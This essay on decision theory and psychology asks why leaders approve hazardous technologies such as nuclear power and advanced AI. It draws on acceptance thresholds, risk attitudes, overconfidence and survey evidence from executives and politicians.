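# Risk attitudes and overconfidence in decisions to pursue dangerous technologies

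## Beliefs, risk attitudes and confidence in a single decision

Some technologies promise large gains to the people who build them but could severely harm people who had no say in the matter. Examples include nuclear weapons and power stations, and many researchers now add advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Often a few leaders decide whether to go ahead. Leaders here are people with the power to start, speed up or stop a hazardous project, such as a head of government, a chief executive or a project director. Economists, psychologists and political scientists explain differently why leaders go ahead when the possible harm is so large, but their explanations draw on a small set of ideas about how a person weighs a gain against a danger. This section introduces those ideas using a single yes-or-no choice.

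### The acceptance threshold

Suppose a leader can build a new technology or leave it alone. If she builds, a catastrophe follows with probability p and costs L. Otherwise, with probability 1 − p, the project brings a gain B. If she does not build, she gets 0. B and L stand for how much the outcomes matter to her, which need not be the same as sums of money. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, she multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Building is then worth (1 − p)B − pL, and it beats doing nothing when

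(1 − p)B > pL, which is the same as p < B/(B + L).

The quantity B/(B + L) is her acceptance threshold, p*: the highest probability of catastrophe at which she would still go ahead.

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good, then B = 1, L = 9 and p* = 10%. A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% should build, since building is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. If the loss is 99 instead, the threshold drops to 1%, and at the same 5% chance the project is worth 0.95 − 4.95 = −4.

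Medicine has used this reasoning since 1975, when the physicians Pauker and Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before treatment is worth its harms. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) retraces the derivation, which sets the expected utility of treating equal to that of not treating and solves for the probability of disease. If treatment brings a benefit B to a sick patient and does harm H to a healthy one, the doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes 1/(1 + B/H). Equivalently, the doctor should treat as long as the probability that the patient is healthy stays below B/(B + H), which is the builder's formula with H in place of L. The paper also adds a weight for the patient's own values. In this version, a patient who counts the harms of treatment twice as heavily needs twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment.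 *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a recent model of states competing to build superintelligence, likewise has each state pause once the risk of catastrophe passes its own threshold.

Some industries set explicit limits on risk. In aviation, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The formula gives a threshold of 1 in 10,000 only if L is 9,999 times B. Developers of the most advanced AI systems have no such common limit and judge acceptable risk against different baselines, such as human performance.

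### Three reasons to disagree

Two leaders can reason correctly about the same project and still decide differently. In the simplest case, one puts the probability of harm, p, at 5% and the other puts it at 20%. If both would build only when p is below 10%, the first builds and the second does not. They differ in risk perception, which is how likely and how bad a person believes a harm to be.

People who agree on p can still disagree about what B and L are worth. Part of this disagreement comes from risk attitude, which is how much risk a person will accept for a given gain when the odds are known. For example, a founder with a fortune of 100 might end up with 144 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. In money, the gain is 44 and the loss is 100, so p* is 44/144, about 31%. But most people get less satisfaction from each extra unit of wealth than from the one before (economists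 measure how fast this happens with a number called relative risk aversion). If the founder's satisfaction equals the square root of wealth, success raises it from 10 to 12 and failure lowers it from 10 to 0, so p* falls to 2/12, about 17%. Personal stakes also affect B and L. A leader who expects fame or high office from success has a larger B than an adviser on a fixed salary, even if the leader has no unusual taste for danger.

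Perceptions of risk and attitudes toward it are easy to confuse, even in the laboratory. Weber and Milliman (1997), in *Perceived Risk Attitudes*, had commuters choose between trains with uncertain arrival times. The commuters tended to choose different trains when the options meant losing time than when they meant saving it. Psychologists usually interpret such a switch as a change from caution to boldness, but the commuters' judgments of which train was riskier also changed. Relative to those judgments, most commuters kept the same attitude toward risk. A second experiment showed the same pattern among investors picking stocks during a run of gains and a run of losses.

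Finally, two leaders may share both their values and their best estimate of p, but differ in how sure they are of the estimate. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, illustrates this with two urns of black and white balls. You have seen a million draws from one urn, half of them black, and know nothing about the other. Your best guess for the probability of black may be one half for both urns, yet many people would rather bet on the first. Standard expected utility theory requires you to be indifferent between the two bets, because your confidence in the probability doesn't enter the calculation. Hill thinks this is a serious weakness in medicine and climate policy, and proposes instead that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs before it may play a role in the decision. The decision-maker works with a range of probabilities that widens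 as the stakes rise, and in one version of the rule judges each option by its worst expected value within that range.

This difference can change whether a leader builds. Suppose two leaders both put p at 5%, with B = 1 and L = 9. One is sure that the true figure lies between 4% and 6%. The other thinks there are four chances in five that it is 1% and one chance in five that it is 21%, which also averages 5%. Under standard theory, both build. Under Hill's cautious rule, the sure leader still builds, because even at 6% the project is worth 0.4, but the unsure leader refuses, because at 21% it is worth −1.1. Defenders of the standard theory point out that people whose betting odds break the laws of probability can be led to accept a set of bets that together lose for certain. Hill replies that the proof assumes everyone must have one price at which they would both buy and sell a given bet,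 and sees nothing irrational in having separate buying and selling prices.

Doubt about p can matter even to someone who rejects Hill's rule. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for a doctor who can run a test before deciding whether to treat. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and tests in between. The unsure leader is in that middle range. If a study could reveal the true figure before she committed herself, she would build at 1% and stop at 21%, and the value of her prospects would rise from 0.5 to 0.72. The sure leader would build regardless of what the study found, and so has no reason to wait for it.

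### What an outsider can infer

Someone who watches a leader build learns only that the leader's p was below the leader's p*. Suppose an outsider puts p at 20% and the threshold at 10%, and is appalled by the decision. The leader may believe that p is 5%, or may accept the 20% but count catastrophe as only three times as bad as success is good, which gives a threshold of 25%. If the outsider objects that nobody knows p well enough to proceed, the leader may feel more certain of p than the outsider does.

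Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, uses the ultimatum game to show how general the difficulty is. In this game, one player proposes a split of some money, and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists had taken this as evidence of a preference for fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six types of proposer, combining two sets of values (caring only about one's own payoff, or about both players' equally) with three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four care only about their own payoff.

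Economists have commonly assumed that people know the true odds, which leaves only preferences to explain their choices. Manski finds this assumption implausible because decision-makers face the same gaps in the evidence as the economists who study them. It is even less plausible for an untried technology, and it makes every leader who underrates the danger look risk-seeking. Observers can make the same mistake about entrepreneurs. Weber and Milliman cite research which found that entrepreneurs saw less risk in their ventures than other managers did, but had no greater liking for risk. Judged by their own perceptions of risk, the entrepreneurs preferred moderate risks.

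Better information can correct a mistaken belief, but it will do little to change the mind of a leader who knows the odds and accepts them. To tell these cases apart, Manski proposes asking people how likely they think different outcomes are, as well as observing what they choose. Economists have asked such questions in surveys since the early 1990s, on matters such as job loss and future income.

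### Overconfidence

Overconfidence is having more confidence than one's accuracy warrants. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that researchers had studied under that name. Overestimation is thinking that one's ability, control or chance of success is greater than it is, as when a student believes he got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking that one is better than others, as when a student guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimate is right, which makes the ranges people give too narrow. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a quantity such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

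A person can make one of these errors without the others. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 quizzes of ten questions each and asked them to assign a probability to every possible score. On hard quizzes, participants overestimated their own scores by an average of 0.79 points but underestimated how they compared with a randomly chosen participant by 1.36 points. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed. Moore and Healy suggest that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so their estimates shift towards what they expected beforehand, especially for others. Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. Ranges given with an average confidence of 90.5% contained the true score 73.1% of the time, and only 55.1% of the time when participants gave them before seeing the quiz. A leader deciding whether to pursue an untried technology is somewhat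 like a participant who has not yet seen the quiz, though trivia quizzes are only indirect evidence about leaders.

A leader deciding whether to build will set p too low if she overestimates her control over the technology. Overplacement is harmful when a leader accepts that the technology is dangerous in other hands but thinks his own team is the exception. Overprecision is harder to spot because it can lead people to underestimate a danger even when their best estimate is sound. Suppose a containment vessel fails if the pressure exceeds the engineers' estimate by more than 2 units. The estimate is right on average, and the engineers believe that their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of an error) of 1 unit. If so, the vessel fails about 2.3% of the time, but if the true standard deviation is 2 units, it fails about 16% of the time. A leader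 with a threshold of 10% would build based on the first figure but not the second.

When the central estimate is already bad, overprecision makes people overestimate the risk. If the engineers expected the pressure to be 1 unit over the limit, they would estimate an 84% chance of failure, but the true chance would be 69%. But overprecision makes people underestimate the danger of projects that look safe, which are the ones leaders are inclined to approve.

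### Who gains and who bears the harm

So far the leader has received all of B and borne all of L. But new technologies often combine private benefits with widely spread risks, as Stafford and Trager (2022) note in *The IAEA Solution*. A private risk falls only on the developer who took it. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), choosing unsafe development raised a player's own chance of a setback but not the opponent's. A shared risk falls on everyone, whoever caused it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the examples of a crisis that escalates by accident and of weapons or techniques that spread out of control.

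If a developer keeps a share k of the gain and bears a share s of the loss, the threshold becomes

p* = kB/(kB + sL).

With B = 1 and L = 9, as before, the threshold for everyone together is 10%. A developer who keeps 80% of the gain and bears 10% of the loss has a threshold of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9), or 47%. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, the project is worth +0.46 to that developer and −1 to everyone together. This developer estimates the odds correctly and has no special liking for risk.

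A developer's shares of the gain and the loss affect the threshold only through their ratio. Someone who keeps half the gain and bears half the loss has the same 10% threshold as the public. Unequal shares can also make a developer too cautious. A developer who captures a tenth of the gain but must pay for the whole loss has a threshold of about 1%, and will reject projects that would have been good for everyone.

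### Four views

The main explanations of why leaders go ahead each stress a different part of this calculation. The first is that leaders have higher acceptance thresholds than the people they decide for, and would build at odds the public would refuse even if everyone agreed on p. The second is that leaders are overconfident, so they underestimate p and, as Moore and Bazerman (2022) argue in *Leadership & overconfidence*, see less need to listen to advisers who might correct them. The third is competition. In a race like the one Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, safety reduces performance and a disaster would strike every state, so almost anyone in charge would cut corners. The fourth is that the gamble is often worth taking, because B, which may include lives saved and older dangers removed, is large enough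 that an honest estimate of p falls below p*.

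## The view that leaders accept more risk than the people they decide for

On this view, many dangerous projects go ahead because leaders accept more risk than the people they decide for. Suppose everyone in a country agrees that a new technology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Given the technology's benefits, most citizens would accept a chance of at most 5%, but the head of government would accept 20%. She therefore builds it, without anyone having misjudged the odds.

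The strongest version of the view is about how societies choose their leaders more than about any one leader's character. If risky careers, promotion contests and power itself all favour bold people, replacing a leader will rarely bring in a cautious one, and better estimates of the danger won't help much either. The view requires only that leaders mind danger less than the people who would suffer the harm, not that they enjoy it.

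### How bold people come to lead

People tend to sort themselves into jobs that suit their attitude to risk, which economists call occupational selection. Someone who wants a seat in parliament must spend years winning over a party, may never get a nomination, and can lose the job at every election. This puts off people who dislike risk. Other jobs show the same sorting, with the self-employed tending to report a high willingness to take risks and public employees with secure posts a low one. Attitudes to risk also seem to form largely in childhood and adolescence, so it is more likely that politics attracts people who are already willing to take risks than that it changes their attitude.

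Promotion can then select for boldness a second time, even when nobody intends it. Suppose 80 of a firm's 100 managers run safe projects that each earn 1, and the other 20 run gambles that earn 1.5 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 0.75 on average. About ten of the gambles will succeed, so if the board promotes the ten managers with the best results, nearly all of them will be gamblers, even though gambles earn the firm less on average than safe projects. Real boards look at more than one year's results and try to tell skill from luck, but they can't do so perfectly.

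The way firms pay executives may also favour leaders who accept more risk. *Managerial attitudes and corporate actions* (Graham, Harvey and Puri, 2013) found that risk-averse chief executives were more likely to receive a fixed salary and less likely to receive bonuses, shares and options. Cautious people want extra money to accept uncertain pay, so a firm that relies on performance pay will find a bold executive cheaper to hire, all else being equal.

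Holding power may also make people bolder. *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006) reports five studies of this idea. In the first two, people who generally felt powerful saw risks as less threatening, as did people whom the researchers had primed, or nudged into a powerful frame of mind. In the third, the researchers activated the idea of power without participants noticing, which affected the risks participants preferred. In the fourth, participants primed with power were more likely to take the risk of unprotected sex. In the fifth, negotiators who felt powerful disclosed more about their own interests, which is risky because the other side can exploit the information.

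These studies support the view less than they first appear to. Participants who felt powerful took more chances because they thought the odds were better. In the builder's formula, power lowered p, the perceived probability of harm, and there is little sign that it raised p*, the acceptance threshold. That fits the overconfidence explanation at least as well as the view that leaders accept more risk. The effect also weakened when the powerful person felt responsible, as one would hope a leader deciding about a catastrophe does. A release on Newswise extended the findings to heads of state and chief executives, although the participants were students.

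Later work has refined the result but has not settled how widely it applies. *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking* (Sekścińska, Rudzinska-Wojciechowska and Jaworska, 2022) reports three studies with 328, 388 and 267 participants. The link between power and financial risk-taking was strongest when the researchers made people feel both powerful and optimistic, and weakest when they made them feel powerless and pessimistic. Optimism again accounted for much of the effect. Feeling powerful for a few minutes in a laboratory is also a weak stand-in for spending years in office, and other laboratories have often failed to reproduce priming results of this general kind. There is better evidence that bold people are more likely to become leaders than that power makes people bolder.

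### Chief executives

If selection works as described, leaders should differ measurably from other people. Graham, Harvey and Puri gave personality tests to chief executives and chief financial officers in the United States, Europe and Asia. American chief executives were much more tolerant of risk and much more optimistic than members of the public of similar age. According to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, where the three researchers work, 80% of these chief executives counted as "very optimistic", compared with 65% of chief financial officers.

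Boldness and optimism are hard to separate outside a test, because either may lead a chief executive to buy a rival company. Graham and colleagues found that companies made more acquisitions when their chief executive was more tolerant of risk, but they could not tell which caused which. Bold executives may push their firms into acquisitions, or firms that plan to expand may look for bold executives. Either way, a bold person ends up in charge of the risky project, as the view predicts. The cause matters more to anyone hoping to fix the problem, because a cautious successor might not last long if the board had chosen its chief executive to suit a risky strategy.

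Cain and McKeon used holding a private pilot's licence as a measure of chief executives' boldness. They found that those with a licence ran riskier firms than those without one, beyond what their pay incentives could explain. This measure avoids the problem of executives giving researchers the answers they think are wanted, though flying a small aircraft is different from endangering other people.

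Evidence from executives' own money makes the gap look smaller. Brenner (2015), in *The Risk Preferences of U.S. Executives*, studied when almost 7,000 executives cashed in their stock options, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. More cautious executives usually cash in earlier. Brenner used this timing to make about 65,000 estimates of relative risk aversion, with a median of about one and a mean of about three. A person with a value of one would just accept an even chance of doubling or halving her wealth. At three, she would risk losing at most about a quarter of it for the same chance of doubling it. So the typical executive in this sample is moderately averse to risk, and a minority are much more cautious. The estimates have the usual weakness that an executive who waits may be confident that the share price will rise, rather than willing to accept the risk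 that it won't.

### Legislators and officials

The best comparison between politicians and the people they represent comes from Germany, where both groups have answered the same question. Each year the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, asks people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing). Researchers put this question to members of the federal parliament and four state parliaments, and 298 replied. *Reluctant to Reform?* (Thomas, Heß and Wagner, 2017) compares the federal members with voters and 106 senior ministry officials.

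| Group | Average willingness to take risks (0–10) |
|---|---|
| Voters | 4.5 (2011), 4.8 (2012), 4.6 (2014) |
| Male voters with higher education | 5.2 (2011), 5.1 (2014) |
| Ministry officials | 5.7 (2014) |
| Members of the federal parliament | 6.4 (2011) |

Men and people with more education tend to report more willingness to take risks, and both groups are overrepresented in parliaments, which accounts for part of the gap. In 2011 the federal members scored 1.9 points above all voters but 1.2 points above educated men. A stricter analysis matched each of the 298 legislators with a panel member of the same gender and level of education and nearly the same age. The legislators still reported more willingness to take risks in general, and also in driving, money, sport, health, careers and trusting other people. The result held when the comparison included only citizens who were very interested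 in politics. Before matching, the gaps were widest for careers and trust. A wide gap on careers would make sense if politics attracts people who can bear an uncertain career.

The researchers also asked respondents to imagine winning a lottery and decide how much of the prize to put into an investment with equal chances of doubling and halving. Legislators staked more than citizens did, but the bet was favorable. Each euro staked would return 1.25 euros on average, so someone who cared only about the average return would stake the whole prize.

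There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. Only 28% of federal members and 24% of state members returned the questionnaire, and some may have handed it to their staff. For every risk except the general one, the latest figures for citizens came from 2009, during the financial crisis, when Germans reported being unusually unwilling to take risks. Thomas and colleagues doubt that politicians exaggerated their boldness, because neither seeking nor avoiding risk is obviously more respectable, but that seems less certain for people who campaign on their leadership. Still, the exaggeration would have to be large to produce a gap of this size, and the officials, who don't campaign, also scored above voters.

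Asking politicians to make a choice avoids some of the problems with self-ratings. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (*Nonrepresentative Representatives*, 2017) gave serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel a problem devised by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Both save 200 on average, so choosing the second shows a preference for risk. Other participants saw the same options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that no one dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do.

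After adjusting for which version people saw, 63% of 154 politicians and 54% of 1,557 citizens chose the gamble, according to the *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"*. The margins of error overlap because so few politicians took part. When citizens are matched to politicians by age and gender, the results differ by country. With both versions weighted equally, 62% of Belgian politicians chose the gamble against 51% of matched citizens, and Israel shows a similar gap. In Canada the politicians were slightly more cautious, at 53% against 57%. The sample included only 43 Canadian and 29 Israeli politicians, and each of these national figures is weak evidence on its own.

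A larger experiment in the same project tested decisions about a programme already under way. Politicians and citizens read about a government loan programme that had cost $500 million and recovered less than planned. Officials wanted another $100 million and predicted that the extension would recover both the shortfall and the new money. About 84% of 382 politicians voted to continue, compared with 71% of 4,415 citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency to escalate commitment after losses. But raising the shortfall from $50 million to $200 million did not make politicians more likely to continue, and if anything made them less likely. Politicians may simply have trusted the officials' forecast more than citizens did. They were also somewhat more likely than citizens to favour whichever economic policy the researchers labelled the status quo. Together these habits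 would make a leader slow both to start a hazardous programme and to stop one, which is not quite the same as being more willing to take risks.

### The objection that leaders resemble the public

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer argued in 2022 that scholars have exaggerated the differences between political elites and the public. He gathered experiments that researchers had run on both groups, covering 162 treatments (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022, *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*). A treatment is whatever the experimenter varies, such as whether a policy's results appear as gains or losses. Elites and the public reacted significantly differently to 39 of the treatments. Some of 162 tests will look significant by chance, and correcting for this reduced the number to 19, or 12%.

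Kertzer also compared the foreign-policy opinions of American elites and the American public in surveys going back to 1975. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year. After he adjusted for demographic differences, which explained much of the apparent divide, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. More recent work by Bram supports Kertzer on at least one subject. In five experiments, local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power.

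Guntermann and Lenz confirmed much of this. After they removed 23 treatments that did not belong, such as placebos, and combined similar ones, the share of treatments that showed a significant difference rose to only 23%. They also compared elites and members of the public who had received no treatment, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the two groups' answers on topics beyond foreign policy.

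They doubt how much the experiments can show, though. Only 28 of the treatments clearly affected the public, and only 30 clearly affected elites. When a treatment affects neither group, their matching reactions don't show how alike they are. Of the 30 treatments that clearly affected elites, 63% affected the public differently. That figure probably overstates the divide, because some of the clear effects found in small elite samples will be flukes. The experiments therefore leave open how similarly the two groups react.

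Even if leaders and the public reacted identically to experimental treatments, they could still accept different amounts of risk. In the disease problem, one of the experiments in Kertzer's collection, describing the outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved raised the share choosing the gamble from 41% to 80% among politicians and from 36% to 71% among citizens. These shifts of 39 and 35 points are almost equal, yet a larger share of politicians than citizens chose the gamble in both versions. Kertzer's analysis compares the sizes of such shifts, whereas the view that leaders are bolder is about how willing each group is to take risks in the first place. High correlations have a similar limitation. If elites were ten points bolder than the public on every question, the correlation between their answers would still be 1.

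Treating a leader's tolerance for risk as a fixed personal threshold is also at best a simplification. Rewording the question changed politicians' choices several times more than being a politician did. Sheffer and Loewen, in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, likewise found that wording altered the risk preferences of 440 American local politicians. A leader may gamble on a technology if she sees it as a way to avoid certain defeat, but turn cautious if she sees it as an optional improvement.

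If leaders accept more risk than the public only because most of them are educated men, then being a leader has no effect of its own, and a parliament with fewer educated men would be more cautious. But the public would still have leaders who accept more risk than it does. Thomas and colleagues likewise argue that a voter whose representative takes unwanted risks is not helped by knowing that gender explains them.

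### From questionnaires to catastrophes

A direct test would ask leaders and the public for the highest probability of the same catastrophe they would accept. The studies above instead measured things like self-described boldness and choices about hypothetical prizes. Scores on the German scale can't be converted into a threshold for acceptable risk. Someone who scores 6.4 might accept a 10% chance of disaster, or only one in a million.

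*Are CEOs Expected Utility Maximizers?* (List and Mason, 2009) came closer by testing unlikely but large losses with real money. The participants were 29 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills and 101 students. The executives first earned at least $100 in other experiments, then made 40 choices between gambles in which they could lose $80, $30 or nothing. In the gambles that List and Mason describe, the chance of losing $80 ranged from 1% to 20%. Students faced the same choices for a tenth of the money. At the end, one of the 40 choices was drawn at random, and everyone played the gamble they had chosen.

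An analysis based on standard expected utility theory found no significant difference in risk aversion between the executives and the students. A more flexible analysis found differences in both directions. For many gambles with a small chance of the worst loss, $80, the executives needed less compensation than the students to accept a slightly higher chance of it. They seemed more cautious than the students when the $30 loss was unlikely, so that they would probably lose either $80 or nothing. List and Mason also estimated what a typical member of each group would pay to make the worst loss less likely. To cut its probability from 10% to 5%, both would pay about $1.70, less than the $2.50 reduction in expected loss. To cut it from 5% to 2.5%, both would pay about $1.35, slightly more than the $1.25 reduction in expected loss. If that pattern extended to real disasters, leaders and the public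 would both give extra weight to rare ones.

This is the best evidence against the view, but it comes from 29 people in one industry who stood to lose $80. Differences in risk aversion that barely affect choices when stakes are small can have large effects when stakes are high. Suppose two people with relative risk aversions of one and three are offered a project that will raise their wealth by 10% if it succeeds and cut it by 10% if it fails. The first would accept a probability of failure of up to 47%, and the second up to 43%. It would be hard to tell them apart in an experiment with a few dozen people. If success would instead double their wealth and failure would destroy nine-tenths of it, the first person's threshold falls to 23% and the second's to below 1%.

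The same arithmetic makes small gambles an unreliable guide to decisions about catastrophes. A slight error in measuring someone's risk aversion in a laboratory becomes a huge error in the predicted chance of disaster they would accept. The calculation also assumes that one formula describes a person's choices at every scale, but List and Mason found that neither executives nor students followed expected utility theory closely even when only $80 was at stake. Neither their result nor the German scores can show whether leaders and the people they decide for differ greatly in the risk of catastrophe they would accept.

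Most of these measures also concern risks that people take for themselves. Someone who gambles with her own savings may be careful with other people's lives, or the reverse. The disease problem does involve other people's lives, and on it the gap between politicians and citizens was modest and uncertain. The German researchers also asked legislators about risks in political decisions, and those who were bold in private life tended to be bold in politics. The researchers had no matching answers from citizens, so their results do not show how far politicians' tolerance for political risk exceeds the public's.

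Leaders who wanted to respect the public's threshold would also have to know what it was. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) uses seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024. It compares what about 4,900 people in the foreign-policy elite thought the American public wanted with the answers of about 13,700 ordinary Americans. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. These answers aren't evidence that the public would tolerate a catastrophe, but they do show that experienced people can misjudge what the public wants for twenty years.

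Institutions can restrain a bold leader, and Thomas and colleagues credit democratic checks and balances with blocking the hazardous plans of political gamblers. How well this works depends on the kind of check. Bold legislators voting by majority won't be as cautious as their voters, because the median legislator is also bold. Vetoes work better because the most cautious body decides. Suppose three bodies must all approve a project, and the highest chance of catastrophe they will accept is 20%, 15% and 8% respectively. The third body will block a project with a 10% chance of catastrophe, even though the other two would accept it. If a company's chief executive can approve the project alone, only the chief executive's threshold matters.

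## The view that decision-makers are too sure of themselves

On this view, most dangerous projects go ahead because decision-makers underestimate the risk, a mistake that better estimates could correct. A leader who accepts no more risk than the public does can still build something the public would refuse. Suppose both would accept at most a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the true chance is 10% but the leader believes it is 3%, she will build.

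A leader could just as easily overrate a danger as underrate it, so the view that decision-makers are too sure of themselves has to explain why their errors lean towards going ahead, and why experience and good advice don't remove them. Where several leaders can each build the technology alone, though, the most optimistic one determines whether it gets built.

### Why the mistakes go uncorrected

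People learn to judge odds by making many predictions and soon finding out whether they were right. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) uses the standard example of weather forecasters to explain why military leaders learn so little. Forecasters predict rain well because they do it often and quickly see the results. They do worse with hurricanes and tornadoes, which are rare. Leaders deciding whether to use an untested weapon have even fewer cases to learn from, and people tend to dismiss a failed prediction as a one-off.

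A run of good luck can make overconfidence worse. If every test of a new technology carries a 5% chance of disaster, ten tests in a row will still pass safely about 60% of the time. A leader who had put the risk at 1% would then feel vindicated, even though ten safe tests are only about one and a half times as likely if the risk is 1% as they are if it is 5%.

Leaders also depend on other people to tell them about problems. McDermott argues that leaders who value loyalty over competence end up with advisers who rarely challenge them because they fear for their jobs or even their lives. Leaders in democracies can also go unchallenged. In 1980, President Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, opposed a planned mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. According to McDermott, Carter held the decisive meetings when he knew Vance could not attend.

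Losing a few warnings at each level of an organisation can mislead the person at the top. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a project has a flaw that would cause a catastrophe, and the engineers would spot any such flaw. Their warning must pass through four managers, each of whom passes on 80% of the warnings he receives, so only 41% reach the leader. If she hears nothing, the chance of a flaw is still about 13%. But if she assumes that any warning would have reached her, she will put the chance at zero. If she would stop the project at any risk above 10%, she will go ahead when she should have stopped.

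Competition for office pressures candidates to sound certain. Moore and Bazerman cite a study of American presidential campaigns in which the candidate whose speeches were more optimistic won nine elections out of ten. This doesn't prove that optimism wins votes, since a president seeking re-election in a strong economy has good reason to be optimistic. But voters treat confidence as a sign of competence, so each candidate gains by sounding a little surer than the other. Moore and Bazerman call this a confidence arms race. Eventually every candidate sounds certain, and voters can no longer learn anything from a candidate's confidence.

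People seem to reward confidence even when they know it doesn't reflect ability. In an experiment, Tenney, Logg and Moore gave participants a maths test, then told some that they had done very well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their real ability. The two groups did about equally well on a second test. Observers who knew that the groups had been assigned at random still bet on the confident group, and lost money.

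Leaders may sound more certain than they are. In early 2020, President Trump told Americans that COVID-19 was under control, but told the journalist Bob Woodward that he was playing it down. A leader who does this misleads others about p without necessarily misjudging it himself, so overconfidence may not explain his decisions. Moore and Bazerman suggest that displayed and real confidence might go together because people who have convinced themselves are more persuasive than people who know they are faking. If so, elections favour candidates who really are overconfident. This is plausible, but the voting and betting results don't test it.

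### How well executives and officials judge uncertainty

The largest study of overconfidence among executives is *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2010). The researchers surveyed senior finance executives every quarter from 2001 to 2011, asking them to predict the return on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, over the next year. The executives also gave a low figure, which they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. If their estimates had been well calibrated, the return would have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time. It did so in about 36% of the 13,346 forecasts.

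The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide. A range covering the middle 80% of actual one-year returns since 1950 would have been 42.2 points wide. Even in the calmest quarters, only 59% of returns fell inside the executives' ranges. The executives widened their ranges when markets were more volatile than usual, but not by enough, and only 24% of returns fell inside them.

Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the executives' overconfidence. In one survey, researchers asked them to work out, without a calculator, how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it every year. Just over half came within a year of the right answer, 20. Those who were further off did not give narrower ranges for the market.

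The executives were also very sure about their own firms' investments. The ranges they gave implied that returns typically vary by 5.3 percentage points, while the return on capital at public companies varied by 36.5. The comparison is rough because Ben-David and colleagues could not observe how each firm's projects turned out. Firms whose finance chiefs gave narrow ranges for the market also invested and borrowed more, and investment rose in the years after such executives took office. The researchers could not tell whether overconfidence caused the extra investment. Some economists would consider that investment a benefit of overconfidence if it pays for innovation.

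These executives were overprecise, but they were not too hopeful about the market. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 2017 and found that the average forecast matched the average return of 5.0%. The executives' ranges implied a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, but the true figure was 17.1, about three times as large. If the engineers who designed the containment vessel in the earlier example were this overprecise, a vessel they expected to fail 2.3% of the time would fail about 25% of the time.

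Because many executives answered the survey repeatedly, Boutros and colleagues could also test whether they learned. After the market return landed outside an executive's range, the next range was only about 2 points wider, from a starting width of about 12. At that rate it would take some 14 misses to reach a realistic width, and by the ninth miss executives had stopped widening their ranges. The most overprecise executives adjusted least. After mid-2011, returns fell inside the ranges only 24% of the time, worse than in the first decade. These executives got a clear answer to the same question year after year, which is far more feedback than anyone gets about an untried technology.

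In a typical quarter of the original study, only 5% to 8% of the executives contacted replied, and they had little reason to think hard about a survey question. The officials in Friedman (2025), *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, may also have had little reason to think hard, but nearly all of those invited took part. The participants were 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries, studying at four defence colleges. Each judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

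Statements that the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Most would have scored better by answering "50%" to every question, and 96% would have scored better if they had been less sure of every answer. They were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took the same survey. The bias appeared in all nineteen groups of officials and was, if anything, worse for predictions than for facts.

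The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they were asked about was true. Friedman asked half of them, for example, how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and asked the other half how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. Officials with the same bias might put the chance that a new system will work at 70% and, if asked about failure instead, put the chance that it will fail at 40%. Leaders who mostly hear proposals claiming that a new system will work would therefore tend to underrate the danger.

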